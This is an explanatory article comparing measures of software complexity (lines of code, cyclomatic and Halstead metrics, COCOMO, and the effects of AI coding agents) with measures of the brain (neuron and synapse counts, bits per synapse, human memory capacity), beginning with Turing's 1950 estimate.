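# Comparing the complexity of software with the complexity of the human brain

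## What is being compared, and why people want a single number

People who compare the complexity of software with that of the human brain may measure the brain by its number of nerve cells or the connections between them, by an estimate of how much it can store, or by the size of the genome that helps to build it. They usually measure software by the length of a program or the size of a computer's memory. People have made such comparisons since the early years of electronic computers, mostly because they want to know how hard it would be to build a machine with human intellectual abilities. A single number seems to offer an answer, since the size of a job and the speed of the workers determine when it will be finished. The answers have varied widely. The inventor Ray Kurzweil used the size of the genome to arrive at a figure of about a million lines of code, while other writers have used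 the brain's size to argue that human-level AI is far off.

### Turing's calculation

The British mathematician Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, made the first full comparison in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He replaced the question of whether machines can think with a test called the imitation game, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to work out which is which. Turing predicted that in about fifty years computers would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of choosing correctly after five minutes of questions. He then considered how large a machine that would take.

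Turing reported estimates of the brain's storage capacity ranging from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ binary digits, so the highest was a hundred thousand times the lowest. He leaned towards the low end. He thought the brain probably used most of its capacity to store visual impressions and only a very small fraction for higher kinds of thinking. He would have been surprised if the imitation game needed more than 10⁹ binary digits, "at any rate against a blind man". For comparison, he put the eleventh edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* at 2 × 10⁹, and the computer then working at Manchester had a capacity of about 165,000.

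None of this was measurement. Three years earlier, in a lecture to the London Mathematical Society that the philosopher Jack Copeland later edited, Turing had already put the brain at about 10¹⁰ binary digits and had already written most of it off to visual memory and other wasteful uses. He hoped then for real progress with a few million digits, especially in a narrow field such as chess. What the 1950 paper added was the cost of the programming. Turing reckoned that he produced about a thousand digits of program a day. Sixty people working at that rate for fifty years would produce

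60 × 1,000 × 365 × 50 = 1,095,000,000 digits,

or about 1.1 × 10⁹, which matches his guess for the game. The match is a little generous. It needs all sixty to work every day of the year, and a five-day week brings the total down to 780 million. It also needs every digit to be right first time, which Turing acknowledged with the proviso that nothing went into the wastepaper basket. "Some more expeditious method seems desirable," he added.

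A larger assumption in the calculation is that programmers have to write everything in the store. Earlier in the same paper, Turing compared a computer's store to all the paper a human clerk uses, including both the sheets for working things out and the printed book of rules. Only the book of rules corresponds to programming. A store of a billion digits might therefore hold a short program and a lot of blank space, and Turing's faster method relies on that possibility.

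Turing proposed programming a child's mind instead of an adult's, and then teaching it. He compared the child's brain to a new notebook, with little mechanism and "lots of blank sheets". The work would have two parts, writing the child program and educating it, and he assumed, as a first approximation, that the education would take about as much work as a human child's. He did not expect the first child program to be good. An experimenter would teach one, see how well it learned, and try another. Turing likened this to evolution, with the machine's structure as the hereditary material and the experimenter's judgement as natural selection. He hoped it would be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who can trace the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change that will fix it.

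Turing hoped that the child machine's program would be small enough to avoid fifty years of work by sixty programmers, but he could not say how small it could be. The machine might be as simple as possible, or it might start with a complete system of logical inference built in. He also saw that rewards and punishments alone are a poor way to teach, since the information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments given. He had taught a child machine of his own a few things, but he thought the teaching method was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a real success.

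Turing was more accurate in expecting that a machine's teacher would be largely ignorant of what went on inside it. In *Can Digital Computers Think?*, a 1951 talk for BBC Radio, he compared giving a computer its orders with planting a seed, since the plant comes up whether or not the gardener understands germination. Researchers who build large language models, the networks behind today's chatbots, are in much the same position. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* (2025), Martin Wattenberg of Harvard made almost the same comparison, to someone who has watered and weeded a tomato plant and still has no idea how it works.

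### The units

A neuron is a cell that receives and sends signals. It receives them mostly through branching fibres called dendrites. If the signals change the cell's electric charge enough, a pulse travels down a longer fibre, the axon, to the synapses, the junctions through which the neuron influences other cells. Caltech's *How Do Neurons Work and Change Over Time?* reports that the human brain has about 86 billion neurons, with trillions of connections among them. The strength of a synapse can change with learning. In one lasting form of strengthening, the receiving cell adds receptors for the chemicals that carry the signal across, and in the corresponding form of weakening it has fewer receptors.

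A bit is the information needed to settle one choice between two equally likely options, and eight bits make a byte. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, introduced the word in print in 1948 and credited it to his colleague J. W. Tukey, according to *bit / byte*, an entry on the etymology site Wordorigins. Turing's binary digits are the same unit. He defined a machine's storage capacity as the base-two logarithm of the number of states it can be in, where a state is the machine's complete configuration at one moment. His smallest example was a wheel that clicks between three positions, which has a capacity of log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. Capacity is the maximum a machine can store, so a blank notebook has the same capacity as a full one.

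A line of code is one line of the text a programmer writes to create a program. It might add two numbers, or tell the computer to repeat a step until some condition holds. A parameter, or weight, is a number that training adjusts in an artificial neural network. Our World in Data's *Parameters in notable artificial intelligence systems* (2025) likens parameters to knobs, most of which set the strength of a connection between two of the network's small processing units. Parameters therefore resemble synapses, which is one reason people so often compare the number of parameters with the number of synapses.

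Computer scientists also sort problems into complexity classes. As Gwern explains in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, these classes concern how quickly an algorithm's running time grows as its input gets larger, which is different from the complexity of a program or a brain.

### What "the brain" and "the software" can mean

A figure for "the brain" may measure its physical wiring, meaning the neurons and the synapses that join them. A complete map of that wiring is called a connectome. The figure may instead measure learned content, such as a language or the faces of friends, or innate design, which is inherited rather than learned.

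The number of connections in a brain and the amount a person has learned do not grow together. According to Caltech, the brain prunes axons and dendrites it no longer needs, a process that can begin near birth and continue into the early twenties. People learn to speak, read and earn a living during those years, so for part of that time the number of connections would fall while the amount learned rose.

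Wiring and innate design can also differ in complexity. In a 1948 report, which Copeland also edited, Turing contrasted the fixed circuits that control breathing and sneezing with the cortex, the brain's outer layer, which he took to be largely unorganised in an infant. He pointed out that French and English speakers differ because the language parts of their brains have had different training. He concluded that an infant cortex would not need any "very complex system of genes", and should be easier to produce by inheritance than the breathing centre. The language example supports only the weaker claim that a child learns French from French speakers. It doesn't show how much inherited machinery a child needs to learn any language at all. Turing based the genetic part of his claim on an analogy with circuits he had designed, whose units he connected at random.

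"The software" is at least as ambiguous. Source code is the text programmers write and read. A compiled program is that text translated into instructions a processor can carry out, and its length depends on the text, the translator and the processor. Running memory is everything the program stores while it runs, and it can be far larger than the source, because a few lines can make a computer repeat a step millions of times. Turing illustrated this kind of repetition with a mother who wants her son to call at the cobbler's every morning. She can ask him each day or pin up one notice in the hall.

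Neural networks have trained parameters as well as code. People, or nowadays AI systems, write the training code that builds the network and adjusts its parameters from data, but nobody writes the parameters themselves. The University of New Mexico's *AI Literacy Faculty Fellows* materials explain that a model with 7 billion parameters has 7 billion numbers that together encode whatever it has absorbed about language, knowledge and reasoning. At sixteen bits each, a common format, those numbers take up 112 billion bits, more than a hundred times Turing's guess for the imitation game. The largest models have trillions of parameters.

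It is unclear whether a neural network's parameters are part of the program or data, because the boundary between the two has never been sharp. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Turing* stresses that in a modern computer programs are themselves data, which other programs can manipulate. Turing met a version of this puzzle when he asked how a learning machine's rules could change if they are supposed to describe completely how it will react whatever happens to it. He replied that the rules that change are more modest and valid only for a time, and he suggested a parallel with the Constitution of the United States. In a neural network, the training code stays fixed, like the constitution, while the parameters change.

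### Four conditions for a meaningful comparison

Three meanings on one side and four on the other allow twelve pairings, and most of them compare things that have little to do with each other. A comparison has to meet four conditions before it bears on how hard a mind is to build:

1. Both figures describe the same kind of object.
2. Both describe it at the same level of detail.
3. Both cover the same functions.
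4. There is a known link from the number to the effort it is meant to predict.

Innate design is comparable to training code, since both exist before learning starts, and learned content is comparable to trained parameters. Physical wiring has no clear counterpart, because a computer's circuits stay fixed while the parameters in its memory change, whereas a synapse is part of the circuit and is also changed by learning. Turing's estimate of sixty programmers doesn't meet the requirement to compare like with like, because he took a figure for what an adult brain stores and treated it as the length of a program to write by hand. His child machine avoids this problem by comparing the program with the brain at birth and the teaching with experience.

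The level of detail is harder to settle for brains than for computers. Turing granted that no machine has sharply separate states, since everything moves continuously, and he called the switch that is either on or off a "convenient fiction". Everyone accepts this fiction for computers and counts bits without regard to exact voltages, but there is no such agreement for the brain. Recording whether a possible connection exists takes one bit. If the connection can have sixteen distinguishable strengths, recording its strength takes four more bits, and listing its receptors would take many more. Describing a brain molecule by molecule and a program line by line will certainly make the brain seem more complex, but a pocket calculator described by its molecules would also seem more complex than an operating system described by its lines of code.

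Turing did consider which functions the machine would need. He specified a blind man because he thought sight took up most of the brain's storage, and a machine that only exchanges typed messages doesn't need sight. A count of all the brain's neurons also includes those that control breathing and move the limbs. It was reasonable to reduce the estimate to exclude functions the machine didn't need, but the size of his reduction, a factor of ten even from the lowest estimate he reported, was a guess.

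Linking a measurement to effort turns it into a forecast. Turing's thousand digits a day is such a link, but it holds only if people write all the digits and each digit takes about the same effort. If the machine is taught, people don't need to write them all. The effort per digit can also vary, because length is a poor guide to how hard a program is to work out from the outside. Turing had set up a program on the Manchester computer, using only 1,000 units of storage, that answered any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict the next one. Anyone trying to copy the brain by watching what it does faces the same sort of difficulty on a far larger scale.

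In *Can Digital Computers Think?* Turing distinguished the size of the computer from the difficulty of programming it. He argued that imitating a more complicated brain requires a larger computer and a more complicated program, but not a more complicated computer. He compared this to two men writing their autobiographies. The man with the more eventful life must spend more on paper and take more trouble over what to say, but paper is at worst a technical or financial problem. Programming a computer to behave like a brain, he thought, was like writing a treatise on family life on Mars while stuck on a desert island, where the author cannot get enough paper and would not know what to write anyway. An estimate of the brain's storage in bits corresponds to the amount of paper needed, so it does not measure how difficult the program would be to write.

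## What lines of code and other software metrics measure

Turing measured programs in digits, but programmers usually measure them in lines of code. A line count is easy to get and gives a rough idea of how much somebody had to write, but it also depends on several choices that don't affect what the program does.

### Counting lines

In Python, a terse language, a function that puts three numbers in order takes two lines:

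```python
def order(x, y, z):
    return sorted([x, y, z])
```

In Java, a more verbose language, a programmer might write eighteen:

```java
static List<Integer> order(int x, int y, int z) {
    if (x > y) {
        int t = x;
        x = y;
        y = t;
    }
    if (x > z) {
        int t = x;
        x = z;
        z = t;
    }
    if (y > z) {
        int t = y;
        y = z;
        z = t;
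    }
    return List.of(x, y, z);
}
```

The two functions give the same answer. Putting each swap on one line would cut the Java version to six lines without changing any instructions. The Python version is short mainly because it calls `sorted`, a routine somebody else wrote. If the count included that library code, the Python version would be far longer than the Java version.

Most counting tools leave out blank lines and comments (notes for human readers). In *CIDR* (2026), a dataset of 4,225 industrial code repositories, the median repository has 14,157 raw lines but 10,384 logical lines.

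Different tools also give different counts for the same software. In June 2026, the technology article *Linux Kernel 7.2 Hits 43 Million Lines* compared four tools on one copy of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. Counting every line of every file gave 43.2 million lines. Two tools that recognise programming languages found about 32.4 million lines of code, and a third found 30.5 million, mostly because it did not recognise the files that describe hardware to the kernel.

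Much of the kernel's code is inactive on any given computer. Most of the kernel's growth comes from drivers, which let it work with particular hardware and do nothing unless that hardware is present. The largest driver, for AMD's graphics chips, has about 6.35 million lines, including long files of hardware definitions that are mostly generated data. Generated code is unusual elsewhere, making up 3.3 per cent of the raw lines in *CIDR*, where the median repository has none. Linux 7.1 dropped more than 140,000 lines of obsolete code, which made no difference to anyone without the old hardware it supported.

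Copying in a library can sharply increase a line count. The Linux kernel's code in Rust, a newer programming language, grew from 36,077 lines to 89,286 in a single release. *Lines by C vs Rust* (daroc, 2026) attributes most of the increase to one existing library that developers had copied in, rather than to normal development work.

### How large some systems are

The Linux distribution Debian publishes line counts for the software it packages. Its figures for version 145 of Chromium, the open-source browser behind Google Chrome, add up to 51.2 million lines, including bundled libraries. Its count for version 6.19.6 of the Linux kernel is 27.6 million, so Chromium is nearly twice the size of the kernel when both are counted the same way.

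Line counts for the Firefox browser vary more. Debian's figures for version 149 add up to 20.6 million lines, with no entry for Rust. Open Hub, a site that tracks open-source projects, lists 32.7 million, including 3.9 million lines of Rust and 4.5 million of HTML, the language of web pages. Another Open Hub page lists only 2.3 million lines for Firefox.

Some companies keep most of their code in one place. *DR.FIX* (2025) reports that Uber has 97.2 million lines of Go code, including 37.9 million lines of tests. *Why Google Stores Billions of Lines of Code in a Single Repository* reports about two billion lines at Google in January 2015. A December 2026 update to *At Google, the future is multiarch*, a post by Ranganathan and Dobson (2025), mentions only "billions of lines of code".

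| System | Date | Lines | What the count includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel 7.2-rc1 | June 2026 | 32.4 million | Code without comments or blank lines |
| Chromium 145 | Early 2026 | 51.2 million | Source lines, with bundled libraries |
| Uber's Go code | 2025 | 97.2 million | Product and test code, without outside libraries |
| Google's shared codebase | January 2015 | About 2 billion | Lines in nine million source files |

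Uber's and Google's codebases are collections of programs. Uber's runs about 3,500 separate services, and Google's covers products as different as Gmail and YouTube. They show how much code a large organisation can maintain, but are poor examples of how long one program can be.

### Branches and symbols

Researchers have tried to measure complexity more directly than by length. In 1976 Thomas McCabe proposed cyclomatic complexity, which measures how much a program branches. To calculate it, draw the program as a graph, with a node for each step and an edge (an arrow) wherever one step can follow another. The complexity is

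V = E − N + 2P,

where E is the number of edges, N the number of nodes and P the number of separate pieces in the graph.

The Java function above has seven nodes: three tests, three swaps and the final return. Each test has one edge to its swap and another that skips the swap, and each swap has an edge to whatever comes next, which makes nine edges. The graph is all in one piece, so

V = 9 − 7 + 2 × 1 = 4.

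The program's cyclomatic complexity is 4, one more than its number of tests. Each of the three tests can go either way, so there are eight routes through the program, but only four are independent, meaning that combinations of those four produce all the others. The Python version has no visible branches and scores 1.

Maurice Halstead's volume, from the same decade, is based on counts of operators, such as an equals sign, and operands, the names and values that operators act on. If the code has L of these symbols in total and n distinct ones, its volume is L × log₂ n. The swap `t = x; x = y; y = t;` has six operators (counting the semicolons) and six operands, so L is 12. It uses two different operators and three different operands, so n is 5, and the volume is 12 × log₂ 5, or about 27.9 bits. In Python, the same swap can be written `x, y = y, x`, which has seven symbols in total and four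 distinct ones, for a volume of 14 bits.

Halstead's volume is the length of the program's text in bits, assuming that every symbol takes the same number of bits. It doesn't measure how short a program for the same job could be. Like McCabe's measure, it changes with the programming language, and Herraiz and Hassan, in *Beyond Lines of Code*, point out that it is hard to say which of two pieces of code in different languages is more complex.

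### What the metrics add to a line count

Herraiz and Hassan avoided that difficulty by studying a single language, C. Entropic Thoughts' *Lines of code are useful* reports that they analysed over 200,000 source files from Arch Linux, a version of Linux. Line count had a correlation of 0.72 with cyclomatic complexity and 0.91 with Halstead's measures, where 1 is a perfect match. The correlations were also high within different ranges of file size. In their chapter of *Making Software* (Oram and Wilson, 2010), they concluded that the more elaborate metrics provided no further information. The exception was header files, which mostly declare what other files contain. These have hardly any branches however long they are, so their cyclomatic complexity is always low.

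*Empirical analysis of the relationship between CC and SLOC* challenges part of this conclusion. It covers 17.6 million Java methods and 6.3 million C functions, and finds only a moderate linear correlation between lines and cyclomatic complexity, because complexity varies more as the number of lines grows. The two results may be compatible. A file with more functions will usually have both more lines and more branches, so the two measures can rise together across files even if the relationship between them varies a good deal from function to function. Cyclomatic complexity probably adds little to a line count for whole programs, which are what people compare with brains, though it may add more for a single function.

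This doesn't show that either measure tracks how hard code is to understand. In *Program Comprehension and Code Complexity Metrics*, Peitek, Apel and colleagues tested whether they do by putting 19 student programmers in a scanner that detects changes in blood oxygen caused by brain activity. Each student read 16 short pieces of Java, with up to 60 seconds to work out what each would print. The researchers removed contextual clues so that the students had to work from the code itself. The students took 32 seconds per piece on average and got 72 per cent right.

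Longer snippets produced more mistakes, with a rank correlation of −0.46 between the number of lines and the share of correct answers. The correlation with correct answers was −0.45 for a Halstead measure of vocabulary, −0.41 for a measure of how many values depend on earlier values, and only −0.09 for cyclomatic complexity. Cyclomatic complexity also showed no relationship with activity in any of the brain areas, while the other three measures had small to medium correlations with brain activity.

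Two of the snippets show why counting branches did so badly. One computes the average of an array and has a cyclomatic complexity of 3, but only 47 per cent of the students got it right, and they took 49 seconds. Another classifies hurricanes and has a complexity of 7, yet everyone got it right in less than half the time. Peitek and colleagues note that readers of the hurricane code could skip the remaining tests once they had found the answer.

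Students' own ratings of a snippet's difficulty were the best guide to whether they had understood it, with a correlation of −0.77 with correctness. They gave the ratings after trying the snippets, though, so they already knew where they had struggled. The experiment also covered only snippets of up to 30 lines, with cyclomatic complexity from 3 to 8. It supports line counts as a rough measure of the work of reading a short function, but it can't establish that a million-line program is a hundred times harder to understand than one of ten thousand lines.

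### Organisation and repetition

*Hierarchical Complexity* (Fernández, 2011) argues that the real challenge in software engineering is high-level organisation, or how a program's parts fit together, and that the usual metrics miss it. Fernández imagines a program in which every part contains seven smaller parts, down to functions of seven lines each. With three levels of parts it has 7⁴ = 2,401 lines, and with seven levels it has 7⁸, or about 5.8 million. The larger program is 2,401 times as long, but a programmer looking for one function has to pass through only four more levels. Fernández admits that the psychological research behind the number seven does not really justify this use of it. Even so, a well-organised program can grow a great deal without becoming proportionately harder to navigate.

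Žižka (2025), in *Statistical complexity of software systems represented as multi-layer networks*, tries to measure organisation while a program is running. He treats software as a network of components that send each other messages, and calculates

statistical complexity = H × Q.

H is the entropy, which is high when messages could go almost anywhere and zero when they always take the same route. Q measures how far the pattern of messages is from completely even. A rigidly ordered system scores zero because H is zero, and a random system scores close to zero because Q is close to zero. By this measure, complex systems lie between the two.

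Žižka simulated networks of 128 to 1,024 components. In some, he divided the components into 2 to 64 layers and let most messages travel only within a layer. At every size, the network with eight layers scored highest. The low scores at the two extremes follow from the formula, so the simulation could hardly have produced anything else there, and the peak at eight layers is specific to the networks he designed. He has not yet applied the measure to real software, which would first require deciding what counts as a component and a message. That choice could change the result, much as the choice of what counts as a line changes a line count.

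The computer scientist Fred Brooks wrote in 1986 that software may be more complex for its size than anything else people make, because "no two parts are alike", at least above the level of single statements. University of Washington course slides quote him as saying that programmers combine similar parts into one, whereas buildings and cars are full of repeated elements. *CIDR* did find some duplication, at a rate of 1.2 per cent in the median repository and 7.1 per cent on average, but most code had no exact copy.

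Brain tissue can be much more repetitive than software. The cerebellum has much the same arrangement of a few cell types across most of its surface. A programmer would describe that arrangement once and repeat it with a loop, so the number of cells is a poor guide to how long the instructions for laying them out must be. By Brooks's reasoning, a million lines of ordinary code could contain more separate design decisions than a million neurons in such tissue.

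This applies only to innate design, since learning can give two patches with the same layout synapses of different strengths. The regularity of one region also doesn't show that the design of the whole brain is short, because that depends on how many different circuits the brain has and how much each varies from place to place.

Brooks also distinguished essential complexity, which comes from the problem a program has to solve, from accidental complexity, which programmers introduce while solving it. Entropic Thoughts argues that a line count measures both together. That makes it a reasonable guide to what software costs, since people have to write and maintain the code for both, but a much worse guide to what the software can do.

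### From lines to person-months

In 1981 the software engineer Barry Boehm published a formula for turning lines into effort, the Constructive Cost Model, or COCOMO. Its basic form is

effort in person-months = a × (thousands of lines)ᵇ.

For an easy project, such as a small team writing a familiar kind of program, a is 2.4 and b is 1.05. For a hard one, which has to work within tight constraints of hardware or regulation, a is 3.6 and b is 1.20. A million lines is a thousand thousands, so the two estimates are

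easy: 2.4 × 1000¹·⁰⁵ ≈ 3,400 person-months

hard: 3.6 × 1000¹·²⁰ ≈ 14,300 person-months

or roughly 280 and 1,200 years of one person's work. Because b is greater than 1, each line costs more in a larger program. Doubling the length of a hard project multiplies the effort by about 2.3.

Programmers still use the formula, sometimes carelessly. One of the tools that sk ran on Linux estimated that rebuilding the kernel would take 595 people 220 months, or about 131,000 person-months. The tool used the figures for an easy project, but an operating system kernel is not an easy project. The figures for a hard project would give about 930,000 person-months. For Firefox, Open Hub estimates 723 person-years from a count of 2.4 million lines, but the same formula gives about 11,000 person-years when applied to the site's other count of 32.7 million lines.

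COCOMO also assumes that the developers know what they are supposed to build. Its estimate covers only the work done after there is a specification, and holds only if the requirements stay much the same until the end. It also requires the length of the program in advance, which developers may be unable to guess for an unfamiliar kind of system. Finally, it assumes that lines of code relate to labour as they did in the past projects Boehm studied, in which people wrote the code.

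The missing specification matters most for a comparison with the brain. If Kurzweil's million lines were right, COCOMO would put the work of writing them at between 280 and 1,200 person-years, which a large company could afford. That estimate would cover writing a program that somebody already knew how to specify, but not the research needed to discover what the program should do.

### Code written by AI

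AI coding agents, which write and change code largely on their own, have also weakened the link between lines of code and labour. Willison (2026) recalls that before these agents, 200 lines of working, production-quality code was an incredibly good day's work for a software engineer, and most days produced 50 or 60. He thinks line counts can still indicate something about productivity with agents because people used to be so limited in how many lines they could write.

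Kwa (2026), writing for the AI evaluation group METR, discusses a report by the AI company Anthropic that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Using the earlier rate to estimate human effort from lines of code would therefore give a figure about eight times too high. Kwa does not conclude that research went eight times faster, because coding is only part of a researcher's job. Assuming that the new lines are as good and as concise as the old ones, he estimates that coding agents alone more than doubled researchers' effective output, though others at METR disagree.

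*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025) measured what happened when open-source projects adopted Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI. The number of lines added rose by 28.6 per cent on average, but speed increased significantly only in the first two months. Warnings from automatic code checks rose by 30.3 per cent and code complexity by 41.6 per cent, and both increases lasted.

*AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) studied projects that adopted coding agents. Among those with no earlier sign of AI use, lines added rose by 76.6 per cent, but commits, the batches of changes that developers save, rose by only 36.3 per cent. The average commit therefore added about 30 per cent more lines. Code complexity rose by 34.9 per cent even after the researchers adjusted for codebase size, so extra length alone doesn't explain the increase. In projects that had already used AI tools, neither lines added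 nor commits changed significantly, but complexity still rose.

The effect of AI coding agents on line counts also depends on the agent. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) compared proposed changes from several agents with those from human developers. Claude and Devin changed significantly more lines than people did, but the differences for the other agents were negligible or not statistically significant. Two companies could therefore report different line counts for similar work simply because they use different agents.

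More code does not necessarily mean more finished software. In *Programmer "Productivity"*, DeLong quotes figures from John Burn-Murdoch of the *Financial Times* on coders using AI. These coders created or edited almost 300 per cent more files, but submitted 150 per cent more work for review and released only 30 per cent more software. Downloads did not increase.

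## Counting neurons, synapses and stored bits

The most often quoted figures for the human brain are 86 billion neurons and between 100 trillion (10¹⁴) and a quadrillion (10¹⁵) synapses. Researchers estimate both totals by counting cells or synapses in tissue samples and multiplying, so their accuracy depends on how typical the samples were.

### Neurons

The best-known neuron counts come from a method called the isotropic fractionator. Researchers break brain tissue down into a liquid in which the cell nuclei are evenly spread, count the nuclei in a small sample under a microscope, and scale up to the whole volume. A stain for NeuN, a protein in the nuclei of most neurons, distinguishes neurons from other brain cells, though it misses some types of neuron.

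The figure of 86 billion comes from a 2009 study of the brains of four men. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, worked out from its published average and range that the four totals ran from 78.8 to 95.4 billion. He then calculated how well such a small sample fixes the average for men in general:

86.1 ± 3.182 × 8.1 / √4 ≈ 86 ± 13 billion.

Here 8.1 billion is the standard deviation (the typical spread between brains), 4 is the number of brains, and 3.182 is the multiplier for 95 per cent confidence with a sample of that size. The average could therefore be anywhere from 73 to 99 billion.

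The only other whole-brain count Goriely found used the same method on five elderly women. It gave an average of 67 billion neurons, with a range of 61 to 73 billion for the true average. The men's brains were heavier, but weight doesn't obviously explain the difference between the men's and women's counts, because among the women, the two lightest brains had the most neurons. Age or small differences in laboratory procedure might explain it.

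Counts for the cerebral cortex alone vary more. *The uniqueness of the human brain* lists three studies with averages of 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion neurons, and in each study some people had at least twice as many as others. The usual figure for the cortex is about 16 billion neurons, or 19 per cent of the brain's total. Most of the rest are in the cerebellum, which greatly affects the number of synapses.

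### Synapses

*On human nanoscale synaptome* estimates the number of synapses by multiplying the number of neurons by the average number of synapses per neuron, then halving the result because each synapse joins two neurons. Halving is correct if the average includes both the synapses a neuron receives and those it makes on other cells. If the average includes only the synapses a neuron receives, the multiplication already counts each synapse once, and halving makes the estimate too low by a factor of two.

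A commonly quoted average for the cortex is 7,000 synapses per neuron. Multiplying that by 86 billion neurons gives 6 × 10¹⁴ synapses, and halving gives 3 × 10¹⁴. But the cortical average doesn't fit the cerebellum, where most neurons are tiny granule cells that receive only about four inputs each. Applying the average to only the cortex's 16 billion neurons gives 1.1 × 10¹⁴. The synapse estimate therefore varies more with which neurons are included than with the disputed total number of neurons.

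The other way to count synapses is to measure their density and multiply by volume. Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, found 449 synapses in a block of rat brain measuring 6 × 6 × 5 micrometres, or about 2.5 per cubic micrometre. Shapson-Coe and colleagues (2024) reconstructed a cubic millimetre of human cortex and found about 150 million, or 0.15 per cubic micrometre. The MICrONS project's 2025 map of a similar volume of mouse cortex contains about 520 million.

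*Human Brain/Cloud Interface* puts the volume of the human brain at about 1,350 cubic centimetres. A brain that size would contain 3.4 × 10¹⁵ synapses at the density of the rat block and 2 × 10¹⁴ at the density of the human sample. Neither figure is a serious estimate, because the rat block came from a tangle of fine branches between cell bodies, where synapses are especially dense, and much of a human brain is white matter, which consists mainly of long axons and has few synapses. The 17-fold difference shows how much an extrapolation depends on where the sample came from.

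A complete connectome would remove the need to extrapolate, but researchers have finished connectomes only for small animals. The map of an adult fruit fly's brain published in 2024 has about 139,000 neurons and some 50 million synapses. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the cost of reconstructing a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the worm *C. elegans* to roughly $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. At $100 each, reconstructing the human brain's 86 billion neurons would cost $8.6 trillion, and human neurons are larger and harder to trace than those of a fish larva.

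Even a finished map would leave much out, because electron microscopes show where synapses are and how big they are, but little about the receptors and other molecules that help determine how synapses behave. Zanichelli and colleagues describe working out a circuit's function from its structure as an unsolved problem.

### How many bits a synapse can hold

To convert a number of synapses into bits, researchers need to know how many different strengths a synapse can have. Strengths count as different only if the brain can set them reliably, so Bartol and colleagues looked for a way to measure how precisely the brain sets them.

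They studied the hippocampus, a region involved in forming new memories. Many of its synapses sit on spines, small knobs on a dendrite, and a larger spine head generally means a stronger synapse. Occasionally one axon forms two synapses on the same dendrite. Both synapses have received the same signals and belong to the same receiving cell, so if their history determines their strength, they should be the same size. Any difference in size measures how imprecisely that history sets their strength.

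Bartol and colleagues found 17 usable pairs in tissue from three rats. The two spine heads in a pair were nearly identical, with a median coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of 0.083. Spines that shared an axon but sat on different dendrites were no more alike than spines paired at random. The largest heads in the tissue were about 60 times the volume of the smallest, so the remaining step was to calculate how many distinguishable sizes fit into that range:

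N = log 60 / log(1 + 2 × 0.083 × 1.015) ≈ 26.

Each size is about 17 per cent larger than the one before. The factor 1.015 comes from a convention in the psychology of perception, under which two sizes count as distinguishable if an ideal observer would tell them apart 69 per cent of the time. With 26 distinguishable sizes, each synapse could store about 4.7 bits (log₂ 26). A stricter threshold of 76 per cent would give 23 sizes and 4.5 bits, so the convention makes little difference.

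The brain can't read that value from a single signal. Many synapses fail to pass on most of the signals they receive. For a synapse that responds to one signal in ten, Bartol and colleagues calculate that matching the observed precision would require averaging over about 1,300 signals, which takes 22 minutes at one signal a second.

Samavat, Bartol and colleagues (2024), in *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory*, reanalysed the same block of tissue. The earlier method assumed that synapses could take every size between the smallest and the largest, even where the sample contained none. The new method sorts the 288 measured spine heads into bins, each as wide as the typical difference within a pair, and counts only the bins that contain a spine head. This gives 24 sizes, and so a maximum of log₂ 24, or about 4.6 bits, per synapse.

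Some sizes were more common than others, which reduces the information. Samavat and colleagues therefore calculated Shannon's entropy,

H = Σ p × log₂(1/p),

where p is the share of spines in each bin and Σ means adding up over all the bins. The result was 4.1 bits. The new method also copes better with unusual cases. Adding one very large spine from an older dataset raises its count from 24 sizes to 25, whereas the old method jumps to 39.

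The Salk Institute (2024) claimed 10 times more information when it publicised this work. The paper itself gives a range of 4.1 to 4.6 bits, which is slightly below the 2015 estimate and a little over four times what an on/off switch holds. This range is uncertain, because the precision was estimated from ten pairs and the number of sizes has a standard error of 5.4.

Other synapses hold less. Samavat, Bartol and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Term Potentiation Produces a Sustained Expansion of Synaptic Information Storage Capacity*, applied the new method to the dentate gyrus, another part of the rat hippocampus. Synapses there had only five or six distinguishable sizes and held 2 bits. Half an hour after the researchers stimulated the incoming axons to strengthen the synapses, they held 3 bits, and after two hours they held 2.7. People who multiply 4.7 bits by the number of synapses in a human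 brain assume that all of them resemble a few hundred from one spot in a rat's hippocampus, but the capacity of synapses elsewhere in the hippocampus differs by a factor of two.

Strength is also only part of what a synapse can record. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* points out that the brain can store information in where it grows a synapse. If a new synapse could form on any of 1,000 cells, its location would carry log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, twice as much as its strength.

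### How much people remember

In *How Much Do People Remember?* (1986), the psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated how much information an adult has retained from experience. He used measured rates of learning and forgetting, and analyses of how much people need to know to perform as they do, rather than synapse counts. His estimates were around 10⁹ bits.

*How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* (Merkle, 1988) describes the experiments Landauer used. People read text, looked at pictures, or listened to words and short passages of music, then took a test minutes or days later. The tests often used true/false or multiple-choice questions, which can pick up even a vague memory. Landauer compared their scores with those of people new to the material. If everyone who read a passage answered a true/false question correctly, and people who hadn't read it did no better than chance, the reading had supplied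 one bit.

Dividing the bits remembered by the time spent learning gave about 2 bits per second, whatever the material. At 16 waking hours a day for 70 years, that rate would add up to

2 × 3,600 × 16 × 365 × 70 ≈ 2.9 × 10⁹ bits

before any forgetting. Merkle thinks the estimate is probably accurate only to within a factor of ten. He also notes that it omits skills such as riding a bicycle, for which Landauer had no rate.

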